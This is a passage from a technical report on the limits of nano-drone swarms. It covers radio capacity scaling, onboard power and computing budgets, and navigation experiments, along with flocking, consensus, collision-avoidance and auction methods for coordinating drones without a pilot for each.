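Going from 10 nodes to 1,000 cuts each node's data rate by a factor of about 17. The network as a whole carries only about six times as much data with a hundred times as many nodes.

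The reason is a conflict over how far each radio should reach. Let r be the range of a transmission, L the average distance that a message travels and λ the rate at which each node sends new data. A message needs about L/r hops, so the network has to carry nλL/r bits a second in total. A longer range means fewer hops. But each transmission also silences other nodes over an area proportional to r², which limits the number of simultaneous transmissions to some constant c divided by r². The load must fit within that capacity:

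nλL/r ≤ cW/r², and therefore λ ≤ cW/(nLr)

A shorter range is better until it becomes so short that some nodes lose contact with the rest. For nodes scattered at random, the shortest safe range is proportional to √(log n / n). Substituting this for r gives the formula.

Gupta and Kumar assume that the nodes stay still on a flat or spherical surface and that each one sends to a random destination, usually far away. They also assume a perfect schedule based on knowledge of every position and message. In their view, movement or incomplete knowledge could only lower the rate. Part of the loss they calculated for randomly placed nodes came from their method. Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues later showed in *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks* that such nodes can achieve a rate proportional to 1/√n, so going from 10 to 1,000 nodes cuts the rate tenfold instead of seventeenfold.

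Splitting the channel into smaller ones doesn't change Gupta and Kumar's upper limit on what a network can transport. Directional antennas reduce interference and so can raise everyone's rate, but the limit still holds as long as each signal spreads somewhat around its receiver. Base stations joined by cable remove the limit, because long-distance traffic then travels by cable instead of radio. Nodes that transmit jointly, like the parts of one large antenna, could also do much better in theory, but they would have to cooperate very closely.

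The formula overstates the capacity available for ground control because it is for destinations spread across the whole network, whereas a thousand drones flown from one place would all send to the same receiver. If that receiver can take in only W bits a second, each drone gets W/n, so going from 10 drones to 1,000 cuts each drone's share a hundredfold.

In Gupta and Kumar's model, drones that transmit only to nearby drones keep the same data rate as the network grows, because pairs far from each other can transmit at the same time. This favours swarms in which each drone reacts to its neighbours, although the messages still have to be short. Zango and Lan cite a case where 20 small drones building a shared map produced about 64 kb/s of traffic, enough to saturate their radios.

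### Forty-nine drones in a room

Researchers have flown dozens of nano drones with very little radio traffic. *Crazyswarm* (Preiss, Hönig and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that flew 49 Crazyflies indoors with three radios. A ground computer uploaded each drone's full trajectory as a mathematical curve, and the drone recalculated onboard, 500 times a second, how to follow it. According to the paper, most of the in-flight computation ran on the drones, although Zango and Lan present the system as an example of computing on the ground.

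During flight, the important data went only from the ground to the drones. Cameras around the room tracked the drones, and the ground computer broadcast their positions 100 times a second. Preiss and colleagues compressed the position reports so that two fitted into a 32-byte packet. At that size and rate, updates for the whole swarm came to about 0.6 Mb/s, roughly a sixth of one drone's video stream under the 3GPP standard. The ground computer repeated group commands such as "take off" several times instead of waiting for replies, and the drones ignored the repeats.

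A position report reached the drones 26 ms after the movement it described. Zango and Lan blame radio saturation for this delay, but Preiss and colleagues, who measured it, found that the camera system accounted for the largest part. They also tested how well a drone hovered when it received fewer updates and relied on its own motion sensors in between. Its average error was 0.58 cm at 100 updates a second, 0.68 cm at 10 a second and 2.18 cm at 2 a second. At the lowest rate it wobbled noticeably but stayed stable. Hovering is an easy test, and a fast turn would leave less room for error.

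Bitcraze, which makes the Crazyflie drone, flew 49 of them with only one radio in 2026. Bitcraze's *49 Crazyflies, 1 Crazyradio, and cflib2* describes two demonstrations. In the first, the drones flew 0.4 metres apart. A central computer sent short commands such as "go to" or "spiral", and each drone calculated its own path. For the second, Bitcraze uploaded complete trajectories before take-off, and the drones flew figures that included a dancing ballerina. The radio had enough capacity left to collect every drone's position every 50 ms, or 980 reports a second in all.

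Both teams saved radio capacity by relying on equipment in the room. Crazyswarm used 24 motion-capture cameras. Preiss and colleagues acknowledge that this system was a single point of failure, but they chose it because its typical errors were under a millimetre, while a decentralised alternative that measured distances by radio was off by more than 10 centimetres. Bitcraze's drones found their positions from laser beams that base stations swept across the room. Neither system would be available in a collapsed building or over a forest, and ordinary satellite positioning is too coarse for drones 0.4 metres apart.

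The drones also had few decisions to make. For the ballerina, software had removed possible collisions from the trajectories before takeoff, so the flight was closer to a light show than to a self-coordinating swarm. An uploaded plan can replace the radio link only while the surroundings match it. If someone walks into the room, either a ground computer has to tell the drones or they have to detect the person themselves. Crazyswarm could handle one such case, in which a person carried an object with tracking markers. The ground computer broadcast the object's position, and each drone calculated its own path around it.

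### Interference and lost links

A radio link can also fail. Walls and hills block signals, and small radios are unreliable even in good conditions. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes flight tests in which the drones checked for collisions themselves. It reports that message delays and losses on light, low-power radios are hard to predict without real-world data. A designer therefore can't assume that an urgent command will arrive.

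In wartime, an enemy tries to break the radio link between a drone and its operator. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine disrupt each other's drone links. When this happens, some drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, depending on how they were programmed before the flight. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a cat-and-mouse contest over radio frequencies in which operators exploit brief weaknesses on the other side, so a link that works one month may not work the next.

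The longer a drone goes without commands, the more it must do on its own. A drone steered with a control stick at 60 km/h travels less than a metre between commands. For drones that fly automatically under a traffic-management system, 3GPP mentions gaps of up to 300 seconds between messages to the drone, in which it could fly 5 kilometres at the same speed. To fly that far alone, a drone has to keep to its route and avoid obstacles, unless the airspace is empty. To find a missing person during the gap, it would also have to recognise one. This does not mean that a drone should continue an attack after losing contact, since its designers could make it turn back or land.

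Drones can sometimes keep an operator connected by relaying one another's signals through a mesh network. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports on Russian long-range attack drones with cameras and mesh networks. Relaying uses some of the drones' shared network capacity, and the connection depends on enough of them staying within range of one another.

### Flying by cable

Ukrainian and Russian forces have also kept pilots in control by replacing the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unreels a glass fibre that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to disrupt. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Russian forces were also using more of them in several areas by November, according to NV's *Russia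 deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

A cable avoids radio interference, so interference alone doesn't force drones to become autonomous. A cable also solves the capacity problem, because each drone has its own link and a thousand cables could carry a thousand video streams. It doesn't solve the problem of the pilots' reaction time and limited attention. A ground computer could replace the pilots, but every drone would still need its own fibre, which has become expensive. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reports that one Ukrainian defence firm saw prices rise tenfold.

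The drone also has to carry the whole spool of fibre, which is a serious burden for a nano drone that can lift only 15 g. Cables work best when drones keep to separate routes, because drones that cross paths or swap places in formation can tangle or cut their fibres.

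## How much can a drone weighing a few grams decide on board?

A drone without a cable or a dependable radio link has to make decisions with the equipment it carries, and a nano drone can carry very little. A remote pilot would want a sharp camera and a strong radio, while flying autonomously would need good sensors and a fast computer, and all of these are heavy. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Ou, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the RealSense D435i, a depth camera that drones of 500 g to 1 kg routinely carry. It weighs 72 g, nearly three times as much as a whole Crazyflie, and draws 3.5 W. A small graphics computer of the kind larger drones use weighs another 70 to 100 g and draws 10 to 25 W.

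Despite this, drones weighing about 30 to 55 g can now avoid obstacles and explore part of a building without a pilot, using simple rules or small neural networks. Machines weighing about a gram have only recently become able to balance using their own sensors and processor.

### The power budget of a 27 g drone

The standard Crazyflie 2.1 has a 250 mAh battery, according to *NanoBench* (2026), a set of flight data for testing control software. At a typical 3.7 volts, it stores:

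0.25 Ah × 3.7 V ≈ 0.93 Wh ≈ 3,300 joules

That averages about 8 W over a 7-minute flight. *AI and Vision based Autonomous Navigation of Nano-Drones in Partially-Known Environments* (Sartori, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) also gives 8 W as the drone's upper limit. The rotors use most of this power. Zango and Lan report that nano drones often have less than 100 mW for computing, or little more than 1 per cent of 8 W.

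Weight costs far more than electricity. The AI-deck, a 4.4 g add-on board for the Crazyflie, has a small camera and a processor called GAP8 that draws 86 mW. According to Zango and Lan, adding the board cuts flight time from about 440 seconds to 340. With the same battery, this means the drone draws about 2 W more, and nearly all of that goes into lifting the board. Basic rotor theory predicts a similar loss, because the power needed to hover grows with weight to the power of 1.5:

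(31.4 g / 27 g)^1.5 ≈ 1.25

A quarter more power shortens the flight by a fifth.

Extra equipment also makes a drone less agile. *NanoBench* reports that the Crazyflie's peak thrust is about 2.2 times its weight. Adding tracking markers and a charging board brings the drone to 41 g and lowers the ratio to 1.5. Less spare thrust makes it harder to brake or turn sharply, so a drone with better sensors may detect an obstacle sooner but take longer to avoid it.

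### Machines the size of insects

The limits are much tighter for Harvard's 80 mg RoboBee. The AI-deck weighs as much as 55 of them. *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle* describes a 2019 version that lifts 2 to 2.5 g per watt. At that efficiency, lifting 80 mg takes only 32 to 40 mW, so a GAP8 processor would use more than twice as much power as flight.

The 2019 version flew without a tether, but its solar cells needed light about three times as strong as sunlight. A more recent flapping machine carries a battery. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* reports that the 984 mg machine, including its 350 mg battery, flew for more than 240 seconds. Its shape helps keep it stable, and the flights demonstrated control of altitude, which falls far short of finding a route.

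Other tiny flyers avoid the tether in different ways. *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots* (Sui, Yue and colleagues) describes a 21 mg machine driven by an external magnetic field, so it has no wire but can't leave the field. *A Stable Coin-sized Helicopter Design with Enough Lift for Autonomy* (Johnson, Arroyos and Donahoe, 2026) presents a helicopter weighing about a gram, with enough lift to carry a power source and control electronics.

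An MIT-led team has made the most progress on sensing and computing, but its robot still gets its power through a wire. In *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot*, Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) equipped a 1.29 g robot with motion, distance and optical-flow sensors and a processor. It hovered for 10 seconds with a typical sideways error of about 2 cm. Before this, the lightest flying robot with all its sensing and computing on board weighed 18 g. In another demonstration, the robot flew around obstacles and landed on a sunflower, but a person chose the route with a joystick and a desktop computer did the calculations.

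The robot's electronics used 120 mW and its artificial muscles 2.04 W. Stabilising its flight took about a quarter of one of the processor's two cores, and Hsiao and colleagues think a simple route planner, making one or two decisions a second, could run on the same chip. Energy is the harder problem, because by their estimate batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 g, roughly doubling the robot's weight.

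### From image to steering command

Drones of a few tens of grams can choose a path from camera images. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna demonstrated PULP-DroNet, a neural network that used 64 mW to guide a nano drone. It estimated a steering direction and the probability of a collision but did not steer toward a destination.

The drone that Ou and colleagues built at TU Delft in 2026 flies to a destination with all its computing on board. At 56 g, it is slightly too heavy to be a nano drone by Zango and Lan's definition.

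The process starts with an event camera, whose pixels register only changes in brightness. As the drone moves, the edges of a pole cross the pixels and trigger them. The camera adds up these changes over 20 milliseconds, counting brighter as positive and darker as negative, and reduces the result to a grid of 64 by 64 numbers. The neural network receives three such grids, along with four numbers for the direction of the goal and the drone's turning rate and speed. It has no map and no direct measurement of the distance to obstacles.

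The network contains 1.12 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the 32 bits per number usually used in training, they would take up about 4.5 MB. Ou and colleagues rounded them to 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values, and the finished program takes up 1.2 MB. The rounding did little harm in one set of 30 simulated flights, where the rounded network reached the goal 19 times and the original 21 times.

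The network produces two numbers between −1 and 1, which the flight controller converts into commands:

turning rate = a₀ × 1 radian per second

forward speed = ½ (a₁ + 1) × maximum speed

If a₀ is −0.5 and a₁ is 0, the drone turns at about 29 degrees a second while flying at half its maximum speed. The flight controller follows each command until the next one arrives, correcting the drone's motion 500 times a second. The network makes 13.3 decisions a second on a processor that draws less than a watt. The drone's average speed towards the goal in simulation was 2.4 metres a second, and at that speed it would travel 18 cm between decisions.

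Ou and colleagues trained the network by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding progress towards the goal and penalising crashes. They then flew the drone through three indoor obstacle courses, with the goal 5 to 10 metres away. It reached the goal without touching anything in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights, 14 of 17 in total. Both crashes on the most crowded course happened in cluttered spots.

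They also compared several methods in simulation, with 30 flights for each figure below.

| Method | Success with plain surfaces | Success with textured surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with perfect distance measurements | 100% | 97% |
| Neural network with event camera | 83% | 70% |
| Hand-written steering rule with event camera | 13% | 17% |

The top two networks had the same kind of training and gave the same kind of commands, but one received exact distances to everything around it. Most of the event-camera network's failures therefore seem to come from the limits of its visual input rather than poor choices of path. Floor markings and wall panels made this worse by filling the image with edges that weren't obstacles.

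### On the drone or on a laptop

Some drones that fly without a pilot still rely on another computer for much of the processing. In Sartori and colleagues' experiment, a Crazyflie had to fly 4 metres past an obstacle made of half-metre boxes. It sent greyscale images over Wi-Fi to a laptop, where a neural network marked the obstacle's position and width. The drone then calculated its speed and turn in less than a millisecond, slowing down as the obstacle filled more of the image and turning towards the side with more free space.

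Across all the settings tested, the drone avoided a stack two boxes high in 76 per cent of runs and a row two boxes wide in 64 per cent. With the best setting, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. The top speed was 1 metre a second.

The laptop's network needs about 1.2 billion multiplications per image, according to *NanoCockpit* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2026). A GAP8 chip running one of that paper's networks performed about 750 million a second. At that rate, the laptop's network would take 1.6 seconds per image on the drone. In that time, the drone could fly most of the 2 metres to the obstacle. Sending images to the laptop was faster, but each still took about 0.2 seconds to arrive. A newer system in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) also makes its decisions on a PC, although its sensors are on the drone.

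NanoCockpit is software that makes better use of the processor on the AI-deck. Earlier programs often took an image, analysed it and sent the result before taking another, so parts of the hardware were idle much of the time. A 2021 successor to PULP-DroNet could analyse 19 images a second but reached only 12.8 in flight. NanoCockpit captures the next image while the processor is analysing the previous one.

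Cereda and colleagues tested the benefit by flying a drone straight at an obstacle from 4 metres away. A network with 331,000 parameters used a greyscale image of 162 by 162 pixels to estimate the probability of a collision on the left, in the centre and on the right. The parameters need about 331 kB when stored as 8-bit numbers, and the GAP8 has 512 kB of main on-chip memory. The team counted a run as a success if the drone stopped between 15 cm and 2 metres from the obstacle.

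In the best case, raising the rate from 5 to 30 decisions a second improved the success rate from 40 to 100 per cent. At 3 metres a second, however, the drone succeeded in only three out of five runs (60 per cent) even at the higher rate. At that speed, it travels 60 cm between decisions at the lower rate and 10 cm at the higher one.

Another of their experiments shows that small size alone doesn't force a drone to make its own decisions. A Crazyflie had to stay 1.5 metres in front of a walking person. With a small network on board, its average position error was 0.80 metres. With a network seven times as large on a remote computer, the error was 0.65 metres, although the results took 169 milliseconds to reach the flight controller instead of 30. Another half-second of delay raised the error only to 0.81 metres. The remote computer was therefore the better choice for one drone with good Wi-Fi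 and a slow-moving subject, but it would be a poor one in a collapsed building or for hundreds of drones sharing a radio band.

### Exploring an office without a map

Drones can also manage without neural networks or remote computers if their task is simple enough. In *A swarm of autonomous tiny flying robots*, McGuire, De Wagter and colleagues (2019) sent six Crazyflies to explore an empty office floor using a "bug algorithm". With this method, a robot heads in one direction, follows the edge of any obstacle, and resumes its course when the way is clear. This takes very little memory or computing because the robot doesn't build a map.

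Each drone started with a different preferred direction. Laser range sensors detected walls, and a downward-facing sensor tracked the drone's movement so that it could detect when it was flying in a loop. When its battery fell to 60 per cent, a drone turned back. It found its way by measuring how the signal from a radio beacon at the starting point changed as it flew. The drones also used signal strength to detect when they were close to one another.

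TU Delft's *Swarm of tiny drones explores unknown environments* reports that six drones explored about 80 per cent of the open rooms within six minutes, which one drone could not have done alone. But over five flights, an average of only four of the six returned.

These losses matter in a search because a drone's footage can be lost with it. Bitcraze's *Enabling Swarm Exploration* (2019) describes a separate test in which four drones with cameras looked for two dummies that stood in for disaster victims. The drones couldn't recognise the dummies. They recorded video on memory cards for a person to examine afterwards. If each drone had a one-in-three chance of being lost, independently of the others, a victim filmed by only one drone would have a one-in-three chance of going unseen, and a victim filmed by two would have a one-in-nine chance. In the test, one drone found a dummy but its camera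 failed, and the searchers saw that dummy only because another drone had filmed it.

In 2019, TU Delft called the resources needed to make detailed maps on such small robots "prohibitive", which is no longer quite true. *Swarm Bug Algorithms for Path Generation in Unknown Environments* (2023) accepts that a Crazyflie may be able to build a map while tracking its own position, but argues that this would use up resources better left for other tasks. *tinySLAM-based exploration with a swarm of nano-UAVs* (2023) reports that the largest swarm relying entirely on its own sensors, with no central control, had fewer than ten drones, far below the 49 Crazyflies that flew with positioning equipment in the room.

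### Little human input, crude decisions

McGuire and colleagues' drones were highly autonomous because nobody steered them or chose their routes, but their decisions were crude. A person looking through a doorway can see at once that a room is empty, whereas these drones could not recognize a room and simply followed its walls. The MIT robot has much finer control of its own body, but a person decided where it went. A high level of autonomy therefore means that a person contributes little to a decision, not that the decision is good.

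Nano drones have trouble with some ordinary obstacles. Bitcraze acknowledges that the range sensors in the office experiment could miss thin objects and plants. The drones did well partly because the office had neither. Newer sensors of similar weight measure distance in an 8-by-8 grid, which Ou and colleagues consider too coarse for wires and slender poles. Moving obstacles are even harder. Zango and Lan list avoiding them reliably as an unsolved problem, and Ou and colleagues leave them for future work.

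Recognition is even more limited, because each network outputs only what it was trained to output. In Cereda and colleagues' experiment, a nano drone could locate a person well enough to follow them, but its network produced only four numbers, for the person's position and the direction they faced. Those numbers can't distinguish an injured person from one who is resting. Sartori and colleagues trained their detector on 1,000 images of four arrangements of boxes, so their results don't show whether it could recognise anything else.

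The images themselves often contain too little information for a judgement. Suppose a camera produces an image 162 pixels wide that covers an 80-degree field of view. An adult standing 10 metres away would be about 20 pixels tall, with a hand about one pixel across. No program could reliably tell from that image whether the person was holding a phone or a weapon. The drone would have to fly closer, carry a better camera or leave the question to someone with other information.

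### Would better chips remove the limit?

Chips have improved. According to Zango and Lan, the Crazyflie's main processor performs fewer than half a billion operations a second on about 100 mW, while the GAP8 can reach 20 billion on 86 mW. This progress made it possible to run neural networks on nano drones, and faster chips will allow larger networks and quicker decisions.

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow*, Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) used a newer chip, the GAP9, to run a network that estimates the distance to every point in an image, information that Ou and colleagues' drone lacked. On a standard set of indoor images, the network's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 81.9 per cent of points. The two best networks in their comparison reached 99.6 per cent, but they had at least 26 million parameters and ran on hardware drawing over 100 W. Crupi and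 colleagues' network had 688,000 parameters and used less than 0.4 W.

An earlier network on the same GAP9 chip had scored only 50.1 per cent, so a faster chip can't explain the improvement. Crupi and colleagues used a larger network, but they also added an ultrasonic sensor and an 8-by-8 laser range sensor to the camera. The laser sensor draws about 286 mW while measuring, nearly three times the power that nano drones often have for all their computing. To save energy, the system turns it on only when the image is hard to interpret. This reduced the energy per image by 90 per cent but lowered accuracy to 77.1 per cent.

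Even a chip that used no electricity would lengthen a Crazyflie's flight by only about 1 per cent, because the rotors use nearly all the power. Zango and Lan expect larger savings from combining separate circuit boards into one, which would reduce weight. For insect-sized robots, the most urgent need is a lighter energy source.

Better chips will let nano drones avoid more obstacles and recognise more kinds of object, but they won't supply details that the camera didn't capture. Anyone who needs those details can use a larger drone with a better camera, but it won't fit into some narrow spaces. The alternative is to send many small drones and accept that each will miss things, which works only if they spread out across different rooms.

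## How do drones coordinate without a pilot for each?

Drones that spread out through a building have to keep clear of one another and avoid searching the same room twice. If each had a pilot, the pilot would watch that one aircraft and send it corrections. In a swarm, the right move for one drone depends on what its neighbours are about to do, and their moves depend on it, so the drones coordinate directly with one another. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight of 100 drones that worked this way. Each drone broadcast its position ten times a second, and its onboard computer issued a new velocity command twenty times a second.

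Every drone in that flight applied the same rules to its own position and to the messages it received. Different rules suit different jobs, such as moving together, agreeing on a heading, avoiding collisions and dividing up tasks.

### Moving as a flock

Most flocking methods derive from three rules that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Separation moves a drone away from neighbours that are too close. Alignment matches its velocity to theirs, and cohesion draws it back towards the group when it strays. Researchers still use the rules to evaluate flocking. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026), for example, scores flights of Crazyflie drones on all three.

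Each rule produces a velocity, and the drone adds them together:

desired velocity = cruising velocity + separation + alignment + cohesion

For drone i and a neighbour j at distance d, simple versions of the three terms are:

separation = p × (R − d), directed away from j, if d is less than R

alignment = c × (velocity of j − velocity of i)

cohesion = k × (d − S), directed towards j, if d is more than S

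R is the distance at which drones start to repel each other, S is the larger distance at which they start to attract one another, and p, c and k set the strength of each rule. A drone with several neighbours adds up the terms for all of them.

Suppose a drone is flying north at 4 metres a second, and a neighbour 8 metres to its east is flying north at 6. If R is 10 metres, S is more than 8 metres, and p and c are both 0.5, separation adds 1 metre a second to the west and alignment adds 1 to the north. The neighbour follows the same rules, so it gains 1 metre a second to the east and slows by 1 to the north. Both drones then fly north at 5 metres a second while drifting apart.

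Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues explain in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018) that flocks following such rules stably in idealised simulations tend to oscillate in real life, because messages arrive late and aircraft can't change speed instantly. The team's earlier system did not handle these acceleration limits properly and did not work above 4 metres a second.

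Their solution was to base alignment on braking distance. A drone that can decelerate at a metres per second squared can lose this much speed over a distance d:

largest safe difference in speed ≈ √(2 × a × d)

At 6 metres per second squared, the allowed difference in velocity is 6 metres a second for a neighbour 3 metres away and 12 metres a second for one 12 metres away. The drone corrects only the part of the difference above this limit, so it matches nearby drones more closely than distant ones. The team also left out cohesion and kept the flock together with virtual walls, which turn drones back at the edge of a set area.

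The finished method had 11 settings, too many to tune by hand. An evolutionary algorithm tried 100 combinations at a time, tested each in a simulated ten-minute flight and used the best to generate the next 100. After 150 rounds it had simulated 2,500 hours of flying. It favoured gentle repulsion that starts far away, rather than a hard push at close range, which the researchers had not expected.

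They then flew 30 quadcopters at the same height, at 4, 6 and 8 metres a second, inside virtual squares 200 to 260 metres wide. The flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes without collisions, even when the researchers added virtual obstacles. On average, a drone's nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 metres away. This spacing is generous, but satellite positioning was off by 2 to 3 metres and messages sometimes stopped for about a second. Each drone also carried a small Linux computer, which a Crazyflie could not lift.

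Nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80 per cent of one another's messages. Reception was almost perfect within 20 metres but had long gaps beyond 50. This pattern suits flocking because the closest neighbours matter most. During a gap, a drone estimated its neighbour's position from the last reported velocity.

### Agreeing on a heading

Drones in a swarm sometimes have to agree on a single value, such as a heading, an altitude or the estimated position of a missing person. They can do this through repeated rounds of averaging, in which each drone replaces its value with the average of its own and those it receives from nearby drones.

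For example, three drones in a line might have headings of 0°, 30° and 90°. The middle drone can receive signals from both of the others, but the drones at the ends can receive signals only from the middle one.

| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Difference between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 30° | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 15° | 40° | 60° | 45° |
| 2 | 27.5° | 38.3° | 50° | 22.5° |
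| 3 | 32.9° | 38.6° | 44.2° | 11.3° |

The difference between the end drones' headings halves every round. At ten rounds a second, it falls below 1° in 0.7 seconds. All three drones settle near 38.6°, a heading that nobody commanded and none of them started with.

It also isn't the ordinary average of the three headings, which is 40°. The middle drone takes part in more averages, so its heading has more influence. The final value is:

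(2 × 0° + 3 × 30° + 2 × 90°) / 7 ≈ 38.6°

The weights 2, 3 and 2 are the numbers of values each drone averages, including its own. Designers who need the exact average can choose different weights. They must also average directions instead of raw numbers, because the average of 350° and 10° should be 0°, not 180°.

Averaging makes the drones agree, but not necessarily on the right heading. If only the third drone had seen the way out of the building, averaging with the other two would have turned it away from the right heading. But if its software froze and it kept broadcasting 90°, the others would gradually turn to 90° as well.

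Agreement also takes longer in a spread-out group, because information travels only from each drone to its neighbours in a round. In a line of a hundred drones, reducing a 90° disagreement to 1° could take more than 10,000 rounds, or over 16 minutes at ten rounds a second. In a ten-by-ten block, where each drone gets information from those directly beside it, a few hundred rounds would be enough.

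### Sharing responsibility for a collision

If two drones on a collision course each swerve far enough to avoid the collision alone, both can then find the way clear, turn back and recreate the conflict, like two people in a corridor who both step to the same side and then both step back.

Reciprocal methods avoid this by having each drone make half the correction. They start from the "velocity obstacle", the set of velocities that would lead to a collision within a certain time if the other drone kept its course. Suppose two drones 10 metres apart are flying straight at each other, each at 2 metres a second, and their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. They would meet in 2.5 seconds. To be a metre apart by then, they need a sideways speed of 0.4 metres a second relative to each other. Both drones make the same calculation, and each moves sideways at 0.2 metres a second, in opposite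 directions.

Each neighbour rules out some velocities, and the drone picks the remaining velocity closest to its target velocity. A well-known version of this method is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance. *CLIPSwarm* (2024), a system for designing drone shows from text prompts, uses it to move drones into formation.

Balázs and colleagues adapted the idea for outdoor drones with separate destinations. This is harder than flocking, where every drone wants to go the same way. Each of their drones repeats these steps:

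1. It broadcasts its position, velocity and destination, and receives the same from its neighbours.
2. It considers flying straight to its destination at normal speed.
3. It checks for threats. A neighbour is a threat if the two would pass within about 12 metres, they are closing too fast to brake comfortably, the drone's own motion is part of the cause, and the encounter would come before the drone arrives.
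4. It deals with the most urgent threat by choosing a new velocity that avoids the encounter, passes on the same side as before and is no faster. Among the velocities that meet these conditions, it takes the one that keeps the most speed in the original direction.
5. It checks the new velocity for threats and repeats step 4 until none are left.
6. It adds separation and alignment terms, which act as a reflex if a neighbour still gets too close.

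The drones don't have to share responsibility for avoiding each other equally. An ambulance drone with priority could plan to leave only about 5 metres around an approaching drone, while the other would still try to leave 12. Two drones flying exactly head-on have no obvious side to choose, but small errors in their measured positions help them settle on one.

For the test flight, Balázs and colleagues sent the 100 drones to random points on the edge of a circle 250 metres across. The drones flew at 6 metres a second in two layers, one 14 metres above the other. None collided, but the closest two came within 1.5 metres, and a few pairs came within the 3 metres that the researchers counted as a collision risk in simulations. The researchers advise anyone repeating the flight to use a larger avoidance distance. Detours, queues and slowing down reduced the drones' average speed towards their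 destinations by about 40 per cent, to 3.57 metres a second.

This method works only among drones that cooperate, because a bird or a drone with a dead radio won't make its half of the correction. The drones detected one another through radio messages and had no sensors for detecting anything else.

### Dividing tasks by auction

Suppose drones A and B have to search two rooms at these distances:

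| Drone | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 15 m |
| B | 20 m | 60 m |

A simple approach is to make the shortest trip first. A flies 10 metres to room 1, and B then has to fly 60 metres to room 2, for a total of 70 metres. An auction can reduce that total. Each drone bids the extra distance it would fly if it lost its first choice. Both drones are closer to room 1, so both bid for it. A would fly only 5 metres further to reach room 2, so it bids 5. B would fly 40 metres further, so it bids 40 and wins. A takes room 2, and the total is 35 metres.

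The drones can run the auction without an auctioneer. Each keeps a list of the highest known bid for every room and the drone that made it. It broadcasts the list to its neighbours, which update their own lists and pass them on. When A's list shows that B has outbid it, A bids on its next choice, and the auction ends when the lists stop changing. In larger auctions, each winning bid becomes the amount later bidders have to beat, and if the minimum increase is small enough, the result is close to the best possible. If B drops out and its messages stop, the other drones can delete its bids and auction room 1 again.

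The Perdix drones may have divided their road in a similar way, but this is a guess. Vásárhelyi and colleagues noted in 2018 that there were no public details about how Perdix was controlled or whether it had a method for avoiding collisions.

If a central computer has every distance, the drones don't need to bid. CLIPSwarm uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the shortest total distance. Ten times as many drones can require up to a thousand times as many steps. That hardly matters when the assignment is computed before a show, but it could be a problem if drones had to swap tasks several times a second.

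### How the load grows

Each drone can fly in a flock and avoid collisions by responding only to its neighbours, so its workload need not grow with the swarm. In Balázs and colleagues' simulations, traffic flowed best at about 13 drones per hectare. Their radios began to lose messages beyond about 80 metres, and at that density a drone would have about 26 others within that range. If each sent ten 100-byte messages a second, the drone would receive about 26 kilobytes a second, whether the swarm had 100 members or 5,000.

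This depends on the drones being spread out. If a thousand drones were all within radio range of one another, each would have to receive 8 Mb/s, four times the top speed of a Crazyflie's radio.

| Method | What a drone receives in flight | As the swarm grows at the same spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking and collision avoidance | Neighbours' positions and velocities | Stays about the same |
| Local averaging | Neighbours' current values | Stays the same per round, but agreement takes more rounds |
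| Auction | The highest bid for every task | Grows with the number of tasks |
| Script written in advance | Almost nothing | Stays the same, but planning beforehand takes longer |

Auctions require the most communication. With a thousand tasks and 8 bytes per bid, a drone's list of bids takes 8 kilobytes. If a thousand drones shared a 2 Mb/s channel, sending every list once would take 32 seconds. A large swarm would therefore need to hold separate auctions in small groups, which may miss better exchanges of tasks between groups.

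Safety can decline as a swarm grows, even if the computing load stays constant. When Balázs and colleagues raised the number of simulated drones from 100 to 5,000 at the same density, average progress towards destinations hardly changed, but the number of dangerously close encounters rose about 270-fold, or more than fivefold per drone. The drones could keep farther apart to reduce these encounters, but traffic would be slower.

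### Through a forest and around a cage

Drones in a swarm without a shared map or satellite positions have to observe their surroundings as well as each other. In 2022, a team led by Xin Zhou at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest, as ScienceAlert reported. The drones steered themselves around branches and bushes and over uneven ground. They shared depth-camera data, so a drone with a blocked path could plan a new one using what its neighbours had seen, according to Ohio State University's *Watch a Swarm of Drones Autonomously Track a Human*. They could also follow a person, and if one drone lost sight of the person, others picked up the trail.

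Much simpler machines can share positions. At a robotics trade fair in Norway in 2026, Bitcraze showed a group of Crazyflies circling inside a small mesh cage. Van der Hoeven reports in *Bitcraze’s Crazyflie Drones Navigate Crowds, and Each Other, at ERF 2026* that each drone broadcast its position and did all its own computing, and that the drones returned to their charging pads without help. The demonstration shows that a 27 g aircraft can carry what it needs to avoid collisions with cooperating drones, but it is little evidence of how such drones would cope outdoors.

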